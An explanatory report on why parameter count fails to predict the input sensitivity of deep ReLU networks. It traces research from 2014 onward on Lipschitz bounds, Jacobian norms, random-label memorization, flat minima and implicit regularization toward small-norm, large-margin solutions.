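# Why parameter count does not predict the sensitivity of deep networks, and what implicit regularization explains

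## What parameter count, sensitivity and implicit regularization mean

A deep neural network is a function built from layers of simple units. It turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output, such as a score for each possible label. The output also depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which training sets from examples. Modern networks often have far more parameters than training examples, so they could in principle match every example and still vary erratically on other inputs. Trained networks mostly do not behave that way. Larger ones often do better on new data, and their outputs do not become steadily more sensitive to small input changes as the parameter count rises. Researchers have looked for the reason since about 2014, and many of their answers involve implicit regularization, which is the tendency of a network's architecture and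 training procedure to favor some solutions over others without an explicit penalty for doing so.

### Networks, parameters and training

Most of the theory concerns networks that use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. A unit in a hidden layer (any layer before the last) multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies ReLU to the sum. The last layer computes weighted sums without applying ReLU. A bias is equivalent to a weight on an input that always equals 1.

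Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers that have weights. The parameter count, p, is the number of adjustable weights in the whole network, including biases. For example, in a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output, the first hidden layer has 2 × 3 weights and 3 biases, the second has 3 × 3 weights and 3 biases, and the output has 3 weights and 1 bias, so p = 9 + 12 + 4 = 25. Doubling the width to six gives 18 + 42 + 7 = 67 parameters. Keeping the width at three and adding one more hidden layer gives 37. In networks with several hidden layers, p grows roughly with the square of the width but only in proportion to the depth, which is one reason to treat width and depth separately.

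Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs match the correct answers on the training data. Gradient descent computes how the loss changes with each weight, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual version, estimates each step from a small random batch of examples.

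A network reaches interpolation when it is trained until it fits every training example exactly. The interpolation threshold is the smallest model size at which this happens, and a network with more parameters than it needs to fit the data is overparameterized. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, 2017) describes the extreme case of a predictor that only memorizes the training set and so has zero training error, but may do hardly better than guessing on new data. The generalization gap is the difference between performance on training data and on new data.

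### Average sensitivity, worst-case sensitivity and robustness to attack

In this report, sensitivity means how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. How much the loss changes when the weights change is a separate property, called sharpness. The basic tool for measuring sensitivity is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. A ReLU network is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into regions, and within each region the same units are active, so the network is a linear function and the Jacobian is constant. Researchers reduce the Jacobian to a single number in different ways, which can give very different results.

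One way to measure sensitivity is to average the size of the Jacobian over test points. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) does this with the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries. If we add random noise of variance ε to every input coordinate, the expected squared change in the output is approximately ε times the squared norm. The average norm therefore describes how much the output typically changes when inputs near typical data are perturbed in no particular direction.

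The Lipschitz constant measures a function's worst-case sensitivity. It is the smallest number L such that the distance between two outputs is never more than L times the distance between their inputs. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, use an equivalent form for differentiable functions, the largest Jacobian norm anywhere in the input space. Here the norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. They also proved that computing L exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. For some architectures, L is not finite. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, note that standard self-attention, the core operation of the transformers behind large language models, has no global Lipschitz constant, and that the available bounds hold only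 for inputs within a limited region.

A function's average slope can be far smaller than its Lipschitz constant. Suppose f has slope 1 on the interval from 0 to 1, except on a stretch of length 0.001 where the slope is 1,000. Its average slope is about 2, but its Lipschitz constant is 1,000. A network with only three ReLU units can compute this function. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, therefore warn that the average Jacobian norm cannot by itself support claims about the Lipschitz constant. They prefer the largest Jacobian norm found on the data, which is at least a valid lower bound on that constant.

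Adversarial robustness depends on the task as well as on the function. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately to make the network misclassify it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, produced such images for every network they studied. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a set size. Reporting it requires naming that size and the norm that measures it, and estimating it requires choosing an attack. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that a stronger attack may always exist, so the measured value is only an upper bound on the true one. One of their networks classified 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, but 0% under an attack that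 could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range.

The choice of perturbation size also matters. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied it in *Adversarial Frontiers*, nearly every defense changed its place in the ranking. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, 17 defenses moved by at least five positions under one norm. A claim that one model is more robust than another is incomplete without these settings.

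A small Lipschitz constant L relative to the margin guarantees robustness, but a large L does not rule out robustness. Suppose the score of the correct label exceeds every other score by a margin γ. A perturbation of length r can change the difference between two scores by at most √2·L·r, so no perturbation shorter than γ/(√2·L) can change the predicted label. A large L can simply reflect the scale of the scores. For example, multiplying all the weights and biases in the last layer by 10 makes the scores, the margins and the Lipschitz constant ten times larger but changes no predictions, on either clean or attacked inputs.

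### Size and sensitivity can vary separately

The smallest possible ReLU network settles whether parameter count and sensitivity have any necessary connection. Let

f(x) = a·ReLU(bx),

with one input, one hidden unit, no biases and two positive weights. For positive x the slope is ab, and for negative x it is zero, so the Lipschitz constant is ab. With a = 2 and b = 3 it is 6.

Replacing the hidden unit with k copies, each with input weight b and output weight a/k, doesn't change the function, because the k terms (a/k)·ReLU(bx) sum to a·ReLU(bx). With k = 1,000, the network has 2,000 parameters instead of 2, and its slope is still 6 at every positive input. In the single-unit network, raising a from 2 to 20 increases the slope to 60 while the parameter count stays at 2.

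The trick works in networks of any size. *Net2Net* (2015) used it to enlarge trained networks without changing what they compute, by copying units and dividing their outgoing weights by the number of copies. *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) showed that splitting units this way can map the parameters of any network to those of any wider one. A wider network can therefore represent every function that a narrower network of the same depth can, with the same sensitivity.

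We also can't learn much about a network's sensitivity from its individual weights, because sensitivity depends on how the weights combine. For example, doubling b and halving a in a·ReLU(bx) leaves the function unchanged, since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c.

### Why researchers expected a link

Parameter count does not logically determine sensitivity, but there were good reasons to expect a strong correlation, since larger networks can represent more erratic functions. A classical measure of this capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. For ReLU networks, Neyshabur reports a bound proportional to depth times parameter count, which is tight up to logarithmic factors. Another measure is the number of linear regions. Novak and colleagues review earlier work which found that the upper limit on this number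 grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width.

A standard construction shows where the exponential comes from. The "tent" function t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 on the second half. Feeding its output into a second copy gives two tents with twice the slope. Ten copies in a row, which take ten hidden layers of two units each, give a zigzag of 1,024 straight pieces, each with slope 1,024 or −1,024. This network has 61 parameters. A network with a single hidden layer needs at least 1,023 units to draw the same zigzag, since each unit contributes only one bend. A deep network can therefore represent an extremely sensitive function with few parameters, but the construction does not show whether training would ever find one.

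The usual upper bound on the Lipschitz constant also points toward depth. Multiplying by a weight matrix W can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value. ReLU never increases a distance. Passing through the layers one after another, a small input change can therefore grow by at most the product of the layer norms:

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_d‖.

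Szegedy and colleagues introduced this bound for neural networks and computed the layer norms of AlexNet, an influential image classifier. The eight norms range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 793,000.

If every layer has a norm of 1.5, the bound is about 58 for 10 layers and 3,325 for 20. A bound of 1.5 per block is easy to reach in a residual network, where each block adds a learned correction to its input. Luo and colleagues give the bound for one block as 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of the correction, so a correction with a constant of only 0.5 yields 1.5. *Parseval Networks* (2017) concluded more generally that the Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) derived a looser version of the bound, which grows with the product of the layer widths if the largest weight is fixed.

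These arguments all have the same gap, because an upper bound limits how sensitive a network can be but does not require any network to come close to that limit. Extra depth raises the product of norms only if the norms stay above 1. At a norm of 0.9 per layer, the bound for 20 layers is 0.12. The width argument depends on holding the largest weight fixed. In the duplicated-unit example with 1,000 copies, the width-based limit is 9,000, while the actual slope is 6. The product of spectral norms gives a tighter bound in that example, because the input layer's norm grows by a factor of √k and the output layer's norm shrinks by the same factor, so the product remains ab.

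In deeper networks, even the product of spectral norms overestimates sensitivity. Scaman and Virmaux explain that this bound is exact only if each activation layer maps the most stretched output direction of one weight matrix to the input direction that the next matrix stretches most. In practice, those directions tend not to align. In their idealized case of wide layers with random directions and one dominant direction per layer, the product is too large by a factor of at least about π for every activation layer, or roughly 100 for a five-layer network. For the image classifier ResNet50, Khromov and Singh found that the bound was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the largest Jacobian norm on the data. Szegedy and colleagues had already cautioned that a large bound does not imply that adversarial examples exist.

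In theory, sensitivity also matters for generalization. Luo and colleagues review results in which the upper bound on the generalization gap shrinks as the Lipschitz constant does. But Neyshabur argues that bounds based on the Lipschitz constant alone grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions, which makes them nearly useless for images. A smooth function plausibly does better on new data, but smoothness alone is far from enough to prove that a network will generalize.

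### Explicit and implicit regularization

If large networks can represent functions whose outputs change sharply with small changes in input, and training usually returns smoother ones, something must restrict the outcome. The restriction may be deliberate, as in explicit regularization, which adds a penalty or constraint that favors simpler solutions. The most common form is weight decay, which adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the loss. When Szegedy and colleagues raised λ from 0.0001 to 1 in a linear classifier of handwritten digits, the average distortion needed to make the classifier fail on every training image rose from 0.062 to 0.14, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Test error also rose, from 7.4% to 20%.

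Implicit regularization acts without a penalty in the loss. The standard example is linear regression with more weights than data, where, as *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) notes, gradient descent converges to the interpolating solution with the smallest norm. A single data point shows why. Let the model be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the one training example have the input (1, 2) and the correct output 5. Infinitely many weight pairs fit it exactly, including (5, 0), (−15, 10) and (1, 2). The gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of the input (1, 2), so gradient descent that starts at (0, 0) can move only along the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2). The only exact solution on that line is (1, 2), which is also the exact solution closest to zero.

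For a linear model, the Lipschitz constant equals the length of the weight vector. Gradient descent has therefore found the least sensitive linear function that fits the data. Its constant is about 2.2, compared with 5 for the weights (5, 0) and about 18 for (−15, 10). Weight decay would have pulled the weights toward the same direction but fit the data less closely. Minimizing half the squared error plus half the sum of squared weights gives a prediction of about 4.17 instead of 5.

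The result depends on the starting point. With the same data, loss and update rule, gradient descent from (4, −2) ends at (5, 0). Initialization is part of the training procedure, so changing it changes the implicit regularization.

Definitions of implicit regularization vary. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Dynamics in Neural Networks with Exponential Spline Activations* (2026) attributes it to the dynamics of the optimizer. Here the term also covers preferences that come from the architecture, because researchers still dispute which of the two contributes more. In the regression example, we can name the quantity that training minimizes, but this may not be possible in every case. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) describes finding such a quantity as the hope of the theory, but expects that no simple one exists for some training procedures. Depth makes the search harder because stacking layers changes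 which solutions gradient descent reaches, even when the network can represent the same set of functions.

Neyshabur stresses that an overparameterized network's training loss has many global minima, which all fit the training data equally well, and that many of them generalize badly. Parameter count can't distinguish these solutions because they all belong to the same network. It affects which functions the network can represent, but something else determines which of them training returns.

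## 2014 to 2018: network size stops predicting overfitting or sensitivity

Until the mid-2010s, standard learning theory gave parameter count a much larger role in predicting overfitting. A class of functions that can produce many labelings of the same inputs will fit some training sets by luck, so a good fit is weak evidence that training has found a real pattern. For neural networks, VC dimension and related measures of capacity grow with the number of weights. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) cites growth, for a network with S weights, of at most about S log S if the units output only 0 or 1, and between S² and S⁴ if they are smooth sigmoids. The number of examples needed for reliable learning grows with capacity. On this theory, test error should fall at first as a network grows, because a larger network can approximate the true function more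 closely, and then rise once the extra capacity goes into fitting accidents of the training set.

### Wider networks that kept improving

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro tested this prediction on networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and shrank the images to 100 pixels. They trained the networks with stochastic gradient descent, without weight decay or other explicit regularization, until the loss reached zero. The usual classification loss never reaches zero, because it keeps falling as the weights grow, so they modified it to equal zero once the correct label's score exceeded the others by a wide margin.

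On MNIST, a network with 32 hidden units could reach zero training error. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, it had 32 × 110 = 3,520 weights for 50,000 training images. Adding more units kept reducing test error, although on the classical account they could only increase it once training error was zero. Test error did not rise even beyond about 455 units, where the weights outnumber the training images.

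Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether wider networks had lower test error only because they could approximate the true labels better. They trained a very small network (4 hidden units for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10) and replaced every label in the dataset with that network's prediction. A network of the same size could now represent the task perfectly, so extra width could not improve the approximation. Test error still fell with width. They then changed 5% of these labels at random to see whether larger networks would fit the noise, and found no significant overfitting. Weight decay helped slightly but did not change the pattern. The pattern also held when they replaced stochastic gradient descent with a method that uses the whole training set at every step, so the randomness of small batches was not the cause.

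They suggested that the explanation was implicit regularization, in which the optimizer leads to solutions that are simple in some sense other than size, perhaps in having a small norm. They compared this to matrix factorization, which is what the same network computes if its hidden units are linear. In that case, the width limits the rank of the resulting matrix, but allowing a large width and penalizing the norm often works better than restricting the rank.

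For ReLU networks with one output, they proved that weight decay on all the weights is equivalent to a penalty on

|v₁|·‖u₁‖ + |v₂|·‖u₂‖ + … + |v_H|·‖u_H‖,

where u_h is the vector of weights entering hidden unit h and v_h is the weight leaving it. The proof uses the fact that scaling u_h up and v_h down by the same factor leaves the function unchanged. This quantity also limits sensitivity. Moving the input a short distance changes the contribution of unit h by at most |v_h|·‖u_h‖ times that distance, so the sum is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The number of units does not appear in it. In the earlier example of a unit with weights 2 and 3, the sum is 6, and it is still 6 after splitting the unit into 1,000 copies. If training did prefer small norms, it would limit sensitivity at any width. But this was a conjecture, and Neyshabur and colleagues wrote that they did not know which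 notion of complexity was at work.

### Networks that fit random labels

The case against size as an explanation became much stronger two years later. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers twice, once on the real CIFAR-10 labels and once on random labels, with the same architecture, optimizer and training settings. The random labels have no relation to the images, so no method can beat 10% accuracy on new images except by chance. The table gives their results without weight decay or data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images).

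| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, real labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

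The small Inception network had a generalization gap of about 14 percentage points with real labels and 90 with random ones. Its size was the same in both cases, so size cannot explain why the gap was small with real labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) starts from the classical claim that a learner restricted to a simple class of functions has a small gap. Test error is necessarily high with random labels, so a small gap would require high training error too, but the training error was close to zero. The class of functions that training can reach is therefore not simple, yet the same procedure generalizes well on real labels.

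The argument also applies to other classical measures. Rademacher complexity measures how well, on average, a class of functions can match random labels of +1 and −1. For these networks it should be close to its maximum of 1, which makes the resulting bounds on test error useless. Uniform stability measures how much the result of training can change when one example is replaced. It is a property of the algorithm and doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't distinguish training on true labels from training on random ones.

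Most of the networks that Zhang and colleagues tested generalized reasonably well without explicit regularization, so it cannot be the main reason they avoided overfitting. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 77.84% test accuracy with data augmentation, weight decay and dropout (which switches off random units during training). Without any of them it reached 59.80%, a large drop but still far above the 0.1% expected by chance. The same network fitted 95.20% of random ImageNet labels without regularization, and 91.18% with dropout and weight decay. Explicit penalties can sometimes block memorization, since the small AlexNet failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels when weight decay was added.

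Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can memorize any labels on n inputs of dimension d. The construction projects the inputs onto a line, in a direction chosen so that no two coincide, and sorts them from left to right. Each input gets its own hidden unit, which switches on just before that input. A unit has no effect on inputs to its left, so the output weights can be set one at a time, each correcting one label without changing the earlier ones. The direction uses d weights, the switching points use n, and the output layer uses n. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images in their experiments (28 × 28 pixels in three colors), the total is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

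The function in this proof would be extremely sensitive because it projects 50,000 images onto one line, where images with different labels lie very close together and the output has to jump between them. Nothing suggests that gradient descent finds this function, but its existence shows that a good fit at the training points puts no useful limit on how a function behaves between them.

Later measurements on transformers support the classical theory's claim that the amount a network can memorize grows with its parameter count, roughly in proportion. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates the capacity of its language models at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds about 0.78 bits per parameter for a different family of transformers trained on random labels, so the constant depends heavily on the setup. The classical theory was wrong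 to infer how a network behaves on real data from how much it could memorize.

### Measuring the sensitivity of trained networks

The random-label experiments compared error rates, which show little about the shape of the learned functions. Novak and colleagues examined that shape directly and on a much larger scale, training 335,671 fully connected networks with widths from 1 to 2¹⁶ (65,536) units and depths from 2 to 65 layers. They also varied the activation function, optimizer, learning rate, batch size and scale of the initial weights. Small configurations were more likely to run, and the few networks of width 2¹⁶ all had depth 2.

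On CIFAR-10, 2,160 networks reached 100% training accuracy. The one with the smallest generalization gap had about 10⁴ times as many parameters as the smallest network that fitted the data. Only a few large networks overfitted badly. The best network also had a training loss many orders of magnitude higher than some networks that generalized worse, so the smaller networks did not do worse because they had fitted the data less closely.

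Novak and colleagues then compared these networks on two measures of sensitivity. One is the average Jacobian norm introduced earlier, applied to class probabilities instead of raw scores. The softmax function converts a classifier's scores s₁, …, s_n into probabilities by setting the probability of label i to exp(s_i) divided by the sum of exp(s_j) over all labels j.

Their other measure counts how often the network passes from one linear region to another. They took a test image, shifted it sideways step by step until it returned to its starting position, and interpolated between the steps to get a closed path through input space. At each point on the path, a ReLU unit has code 1 if active and 0 if not. The path enters a new region whenever a unit's code flips, and the transition count is the total number of flips. Roughly, the Jacobian norm measures how steep the function is within a region,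 and the transition count measures how often the slope changes.

Only the Jacobian norm tracked the generalization gap across the whole collection, and it did so on all four image datasets in the study. The transition count depended too strongly on the number of units. For example, in the one-unit network a·ReLU(bx), a path through x = 0 flips one unit. Splitting that unit into 1,000 copies that together compute the same function makes the same path flip 1,000 units. Raising a from 2 to 20 in the original network makes the function ten times steeper but leaves the count at 1.

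Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that the average number of linear regions along a line segment is proportional to the number of units when the initial weights are random. A unit adds a boundary wherever its input crosses its threshold. With random weights, that input does not oscillate much along a line, so each unit adds a roughly constant number of boundaries. In their MNIST experiments, the count began at about one region per unit and stayed within a small factor of that throughout training.

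Hanin and Rolnick found that adding slight random noise to the weights of the earlier zigzag network destroys most of its many linear regions. Across networks of different sizes, the number of regions depends mostly on the number of units, but it may still be informative about a single network over time. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes experiments in which the number of regions near the data fell sharply late in training, while adversarial robustness rose.

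### Paired comparisons and distance from the data

A correlation across thousands of varied networks could come from almost any difference between them. Novak and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that shared every setting except one:

- Networks trained on random labels had larger generalization gaps and higher Jacobian norms than those trained on real labels.
- Data augmentation, in the form of small shifts and horizontal flips, reduced both.
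- ReLU networks had smaller gaps and lower norms than networks with HardSigmoid units, whose output cannot leave the range from 0 to 1. This was a surprise, since ReLU outputs have no upper limit.
- Full-batch training, which uses all 50,000 images at every step, gave larger gaps and higher norms than training on small batches.

The transition count changed in the same direction as the gap in every comparison except full-batch versus small-batch training. The two networks in each comparison have the same number of units, and differences in that number are the main reason the count fails across the whole collection.

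These comparisons are better evidence than the overall correlation, but some are better controlled than others. The full-batch networks were trained with L-BFGS, which also estimates the curvature of the loss, so the algorithm changed along with the batch size. Few networks with data augmentation reached 100% training accuracy, so Novak and colleagues dropped that requirement and instead checked that augmentation had improved test accuracy. In all four comparisons, the change in setting could have affected sensitivity and generalization separately.

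The same study found that sensitivity depends strongly on where in the input space it is measured. Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on MNIST 128 times and followed its output around an ellipse passing through three training images of different digits. The Jacobian norm dropped sharply near each training image. Along random ellipses, which almost never pass near a realistic image, the norm stayed uniform. The norm was also lower between images of the same digit than between images of different digits.

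Part of that drop might come from the softmax, because a network usually gives one class a probability close to 1 near its training images, and the probabilities then barely change. But the density of transitions, which does not depend on the softmax, also fell near the training images, so the function itself is simpler there. An average over test images therefore describes a small part of the input space where the function varies unusually little, and is weak evidence about the rest.

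### What the softmax hides

The softmax is a more serious problem when comparing different networks. With two labels, the derivative of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the derivative of the difference between the scores. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p = 0.5, but about 0.01 when p is 0.99 or 0.01, so a network that is confidently wrong looks as insensitive as one that is confidently right. Novak and colleagues derived a similar relation for any number of labels, and they observed misclassified test images with Jacobian norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones.

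If the difference between two scores is 1 at some input and has slope 1 there, the slope of the softmax probability is about 0.197. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 10, as in the earlier example, raises the slope of the difference to 10 but lowers the slope of the probability to about 0.00045, because the softmax has saturated.

The Jacobian norm of the probabilities mixes the steepness of the function with the network's confidence, so some of its success in predicting test performance may come from confidence alone. A network that fits every training image but makes low-confidence predictions on many test images will have a high average norm, and it will probably make many mistakes. Novak and colleagues reported that the Jacobian of the raw scores predicted test performance less well, as one would expect if confidence explained part of the norm's success.

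Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, found the opposite ordering. In VGG and ResNet convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the Jacobian norm had a correlation with test loss of 0.116 when measured after the softmax and 0.414 when measured before it. Their own measure, the variance of the change in output when random noise is added to the input, correlated more strongly in both positions, at 0.381 after the softmax and 0.648 before it.

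Novak and colleagues predicted the gap in accuracy, which does not depend on the scale of the scores. Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran predicted test loss, which does. They note that dividing all the scores by a constant α leaves accuracy unchanged but divides the test loss by roughly α and their sensitivity measure by α². Raw sensitivity and test loss can therefore rise and fall together because the scale of the scores changes, even if accuracy does not. Neither study shows that one version of the Jacobian is better for all purposes, so a claim that sensitivity predicts generalization has to specify both the version and the quantity being predicted.

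### Later tests of the correlation

Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran extended the link between sensitivity and test performance beyond fully connected networks. They also found that networks of equal size can differ widely in sensitivity. When they trained a fully connected network and a small convolutional network, each with about 450,000 parameters, on a subset of CIFAR-10, the convolutional network had much lower sensitivity and test loss. Some convolutional networks with more parameters than the fully connected networks also had lower sensitivity and test loss.

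More recent evidence is weaker. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, changed one training setting at a time, and checked whether various measures ranked the resulting networks correctly. A measure scores 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no relation. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the input, the measure closest to the Jacobian norm, scored −0.03 for the ordinary generalization gap and 0.18 when the test images were corrupted. Parameter count scored −0.02 for the ordinary gap, but only one of the three architectures varied in size, and for that one it scored −0.05.

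Nakai and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss on training images, while Novak and colleagues computed the Jacobian of the probabilities on test images, so the later experiment does not exactly repeat the 2018 one. The softmax affects the loss gradient too, and *Neural Expansion* (2026) derives a bound in which this gradient shrinks to zero as the probability of the correct label approaches 1. On training images that a network already fits, most of the variation in the gradient may therefore reflect confidence. The result still counts against treating input sensitivity as a general predictor, and *Position* (2025) reports that small changes to the learning rate or optimizer can greatly change many such measures while barely affecting accuracy. Sensitivity still has a role in theoretical work, where *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*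 (2026) relates generalization error to a sensitivity term and to the dimension of the network's internal representations, but its experiments mainly concern the dimension.

Novak and colleagues attribute their correlation to a property of natural images, which is that a small change to the pixels rarely changes the right answer. They warn against assuming that the correlation holds for tasks such as weather forecasting. Low sensitivity would be wrong for some tasks, such as computing the parity of a string of bits, where flipping any single bit changes the answer.

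Novak and colleagues acknowledge that, even for images, the correlation does not explain why large networks tend to end up less sensitive. They conjecture that a small network can barely fit the data and needs extreme weights to do so, whereas a large one can fit the same data in many more ways, some of them smoother. This would explain why smooth solutions exist in large networks, but not why gradient descent reaches them.

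## From 2016: flat minima, small norms and harmless overfitting as explanations

In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues trained each of six networks with small batches and, separately, with large ones. Both versions of a network had the same parameter count and fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the large-batch version did worse on new data in all six cases. Keskar and colleagues attributed the difference to sharpness, or how fast the loss rises when the weights change. Other researchers proposed explanations based on the size of the weights, the distribution of the inputs, or the length of the shortest description of the trained network. Under all these explanations, a network can gain parameters without overfitting, but they have different implications for sensitivity.

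### Flat minima

The small batches contained 256 examples and the large ones a tenth of the training set. With large batches, test accuracy fell from 80.0% to 77.3% for one convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and from 63.1% to 57.8% for a deeper network on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Keskar and colleagues measured sharpness by letting each weight w move by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1) and searching for the largest increase in training loss, as a percentage of one plus the original loss. For the CIFAR-10 network, sharpness was about 29 after small-batch training and 707 after large-batch training.

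Their explanation is that small batches give noisy estimates of the gradient, and the noise pushes the weights out of narrow valleys in the loss but not out of wide ones. A wide valley, or flat minimum, should generalize better because its weights don't need to be precise. We can round them coarsely without raising the loss much, so the network has a short description, and models with short descriptions tend to generalize.

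Batch size itself may not cause the accuracy gap, because large batches also mean fewer updates for the same number of passes through the data. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes experiments in which the gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted the number of updates.

A more basic problem is that sharpness depends on a network's parameters as well as on the function they compute. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses the fact that one layer of a ReLU network can be scaled up and the next scaled down by the same factor without changing the function. For the earlier one-unit network a·ReLU(bx) with a single training example x = 1, y = 6, the loss is ½(ab − 6)². Wherever the network fits this example exactly, the largest second derivative of the loss in any direction is a² + b². That is 13 for a = 2 and b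 = 3, but about 90,000 for a = 0.02 and b = 300, although both pairs give the same function. Dinh and colleagues proved that almost any minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer can be made as sharp as we like without changing the function. They also proved that the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays nearly constant always has infinite volume, so its volume can't be used to rank minima either.

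Good generalization therefore does not require flatness. The proof does not show whether training ever reaches such lopsided weights. Researchers later designed sharpness measures to correct for rescaling, but *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that other rescalings, such as those of single neurons, can still change their values.

Flatness does limit sensitivity. In the one-unit network, the slope ab is at most half the sharpness, a² + b², so a flat minimum must have a gentle slope, but the slope at a sharp minimum can be gentle or steep. For example, a slope of 6 requires a sharpness of at least 12, reached when a and b both equal √6. Similar inequalities link weight gradients to input gradients in deeper networks.

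MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023), in *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*, argue that flatness helps generalization only to the extent that it lowers the Jacobian norm. Sharpness and the Jacobian norm often fall together because the largest curvatures of the loss depend partly on the Jacobians of all the layers after the first. They treat this relationship as an assumption that holds under certain conditions, since the omission of the first layer and the shape of the loss can each make it fail. In their experiments with various kinds of regularization, the Jacobian norm always correlated better with the generalization gap than sharpness did.

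Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found a counterexample that does not depend on artificial rescaling. They trained one network on 60 MNIST images and another on all 60,000, then measured the training loss of both on the 60 images alone. Both networks fit those images, so both are minima of the same loss. The network trained on the full dataset reached about 98% test accuracy, compared with 68% for the other, yet it was the sharper minimum, in that the region around it where the loss stayed below 0.1 was much smaller.

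The same study also found cases that fit the flat-minima account. Training on extra images with wrong labels gave sharper solutions that generalized worse. On a fixed dataset, small batches gave flatter solutions and better accuracy, as did sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that searches for flat minima. But in a modular arithmetic task, prolonged training on the same data made the solution sharper while test accuracy rose dramatically. Whether flatter solutions generalize better therefore depends on what made them flatter.

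Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, reached a similar conclusion for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Flatness provably implies generalization in some settings, but in others, some of the flattest solutions generalize badly. In those settings, algorithms that minimize sharpness sometimes fail to generalize, but sometimes they succeed, and then something other than flatness must be responsible.

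### Large margins and small norms

Gradient descent can also favor one solution over another without noise from small batches. Consider a linear classifier that predicts the sign of w·x and classifies every training example correctly. Training keeps making w longer, because this always lowers the usual classification loss. Suppose two examples lie at distances 1 and 2 from the decision boundary. When w has length 1, their losses are roughly e⁻¹ and e⁻², so the nearer example affects the gradient about 2.7 times as much. When w has length 10, the ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The nearest examples come to dominate training, which turns w to move the boundary away from them.

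*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) credits Soudry and colleagues (2018) with proving that gradient descent on linearly separable data converges to the maximum-margin solution, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. If we fix the scale by requiring every training example to have a score of at least 1 on the correct side, the maximum-margin classifier is the one with the shortest w. It is therefore the least sensitive linear classifier that meets this requirement, as measured by the Lipschitz constant, whatever the number of weights.

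A large margin can also guarantee good performance on new data. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) compares two bounds for such a classifier with p weights and n examples. The VC bound grows with p/n and is useless when p is much larger than n. The margin bound depends on n and on the margin relative to the spread of the data, but not on p.

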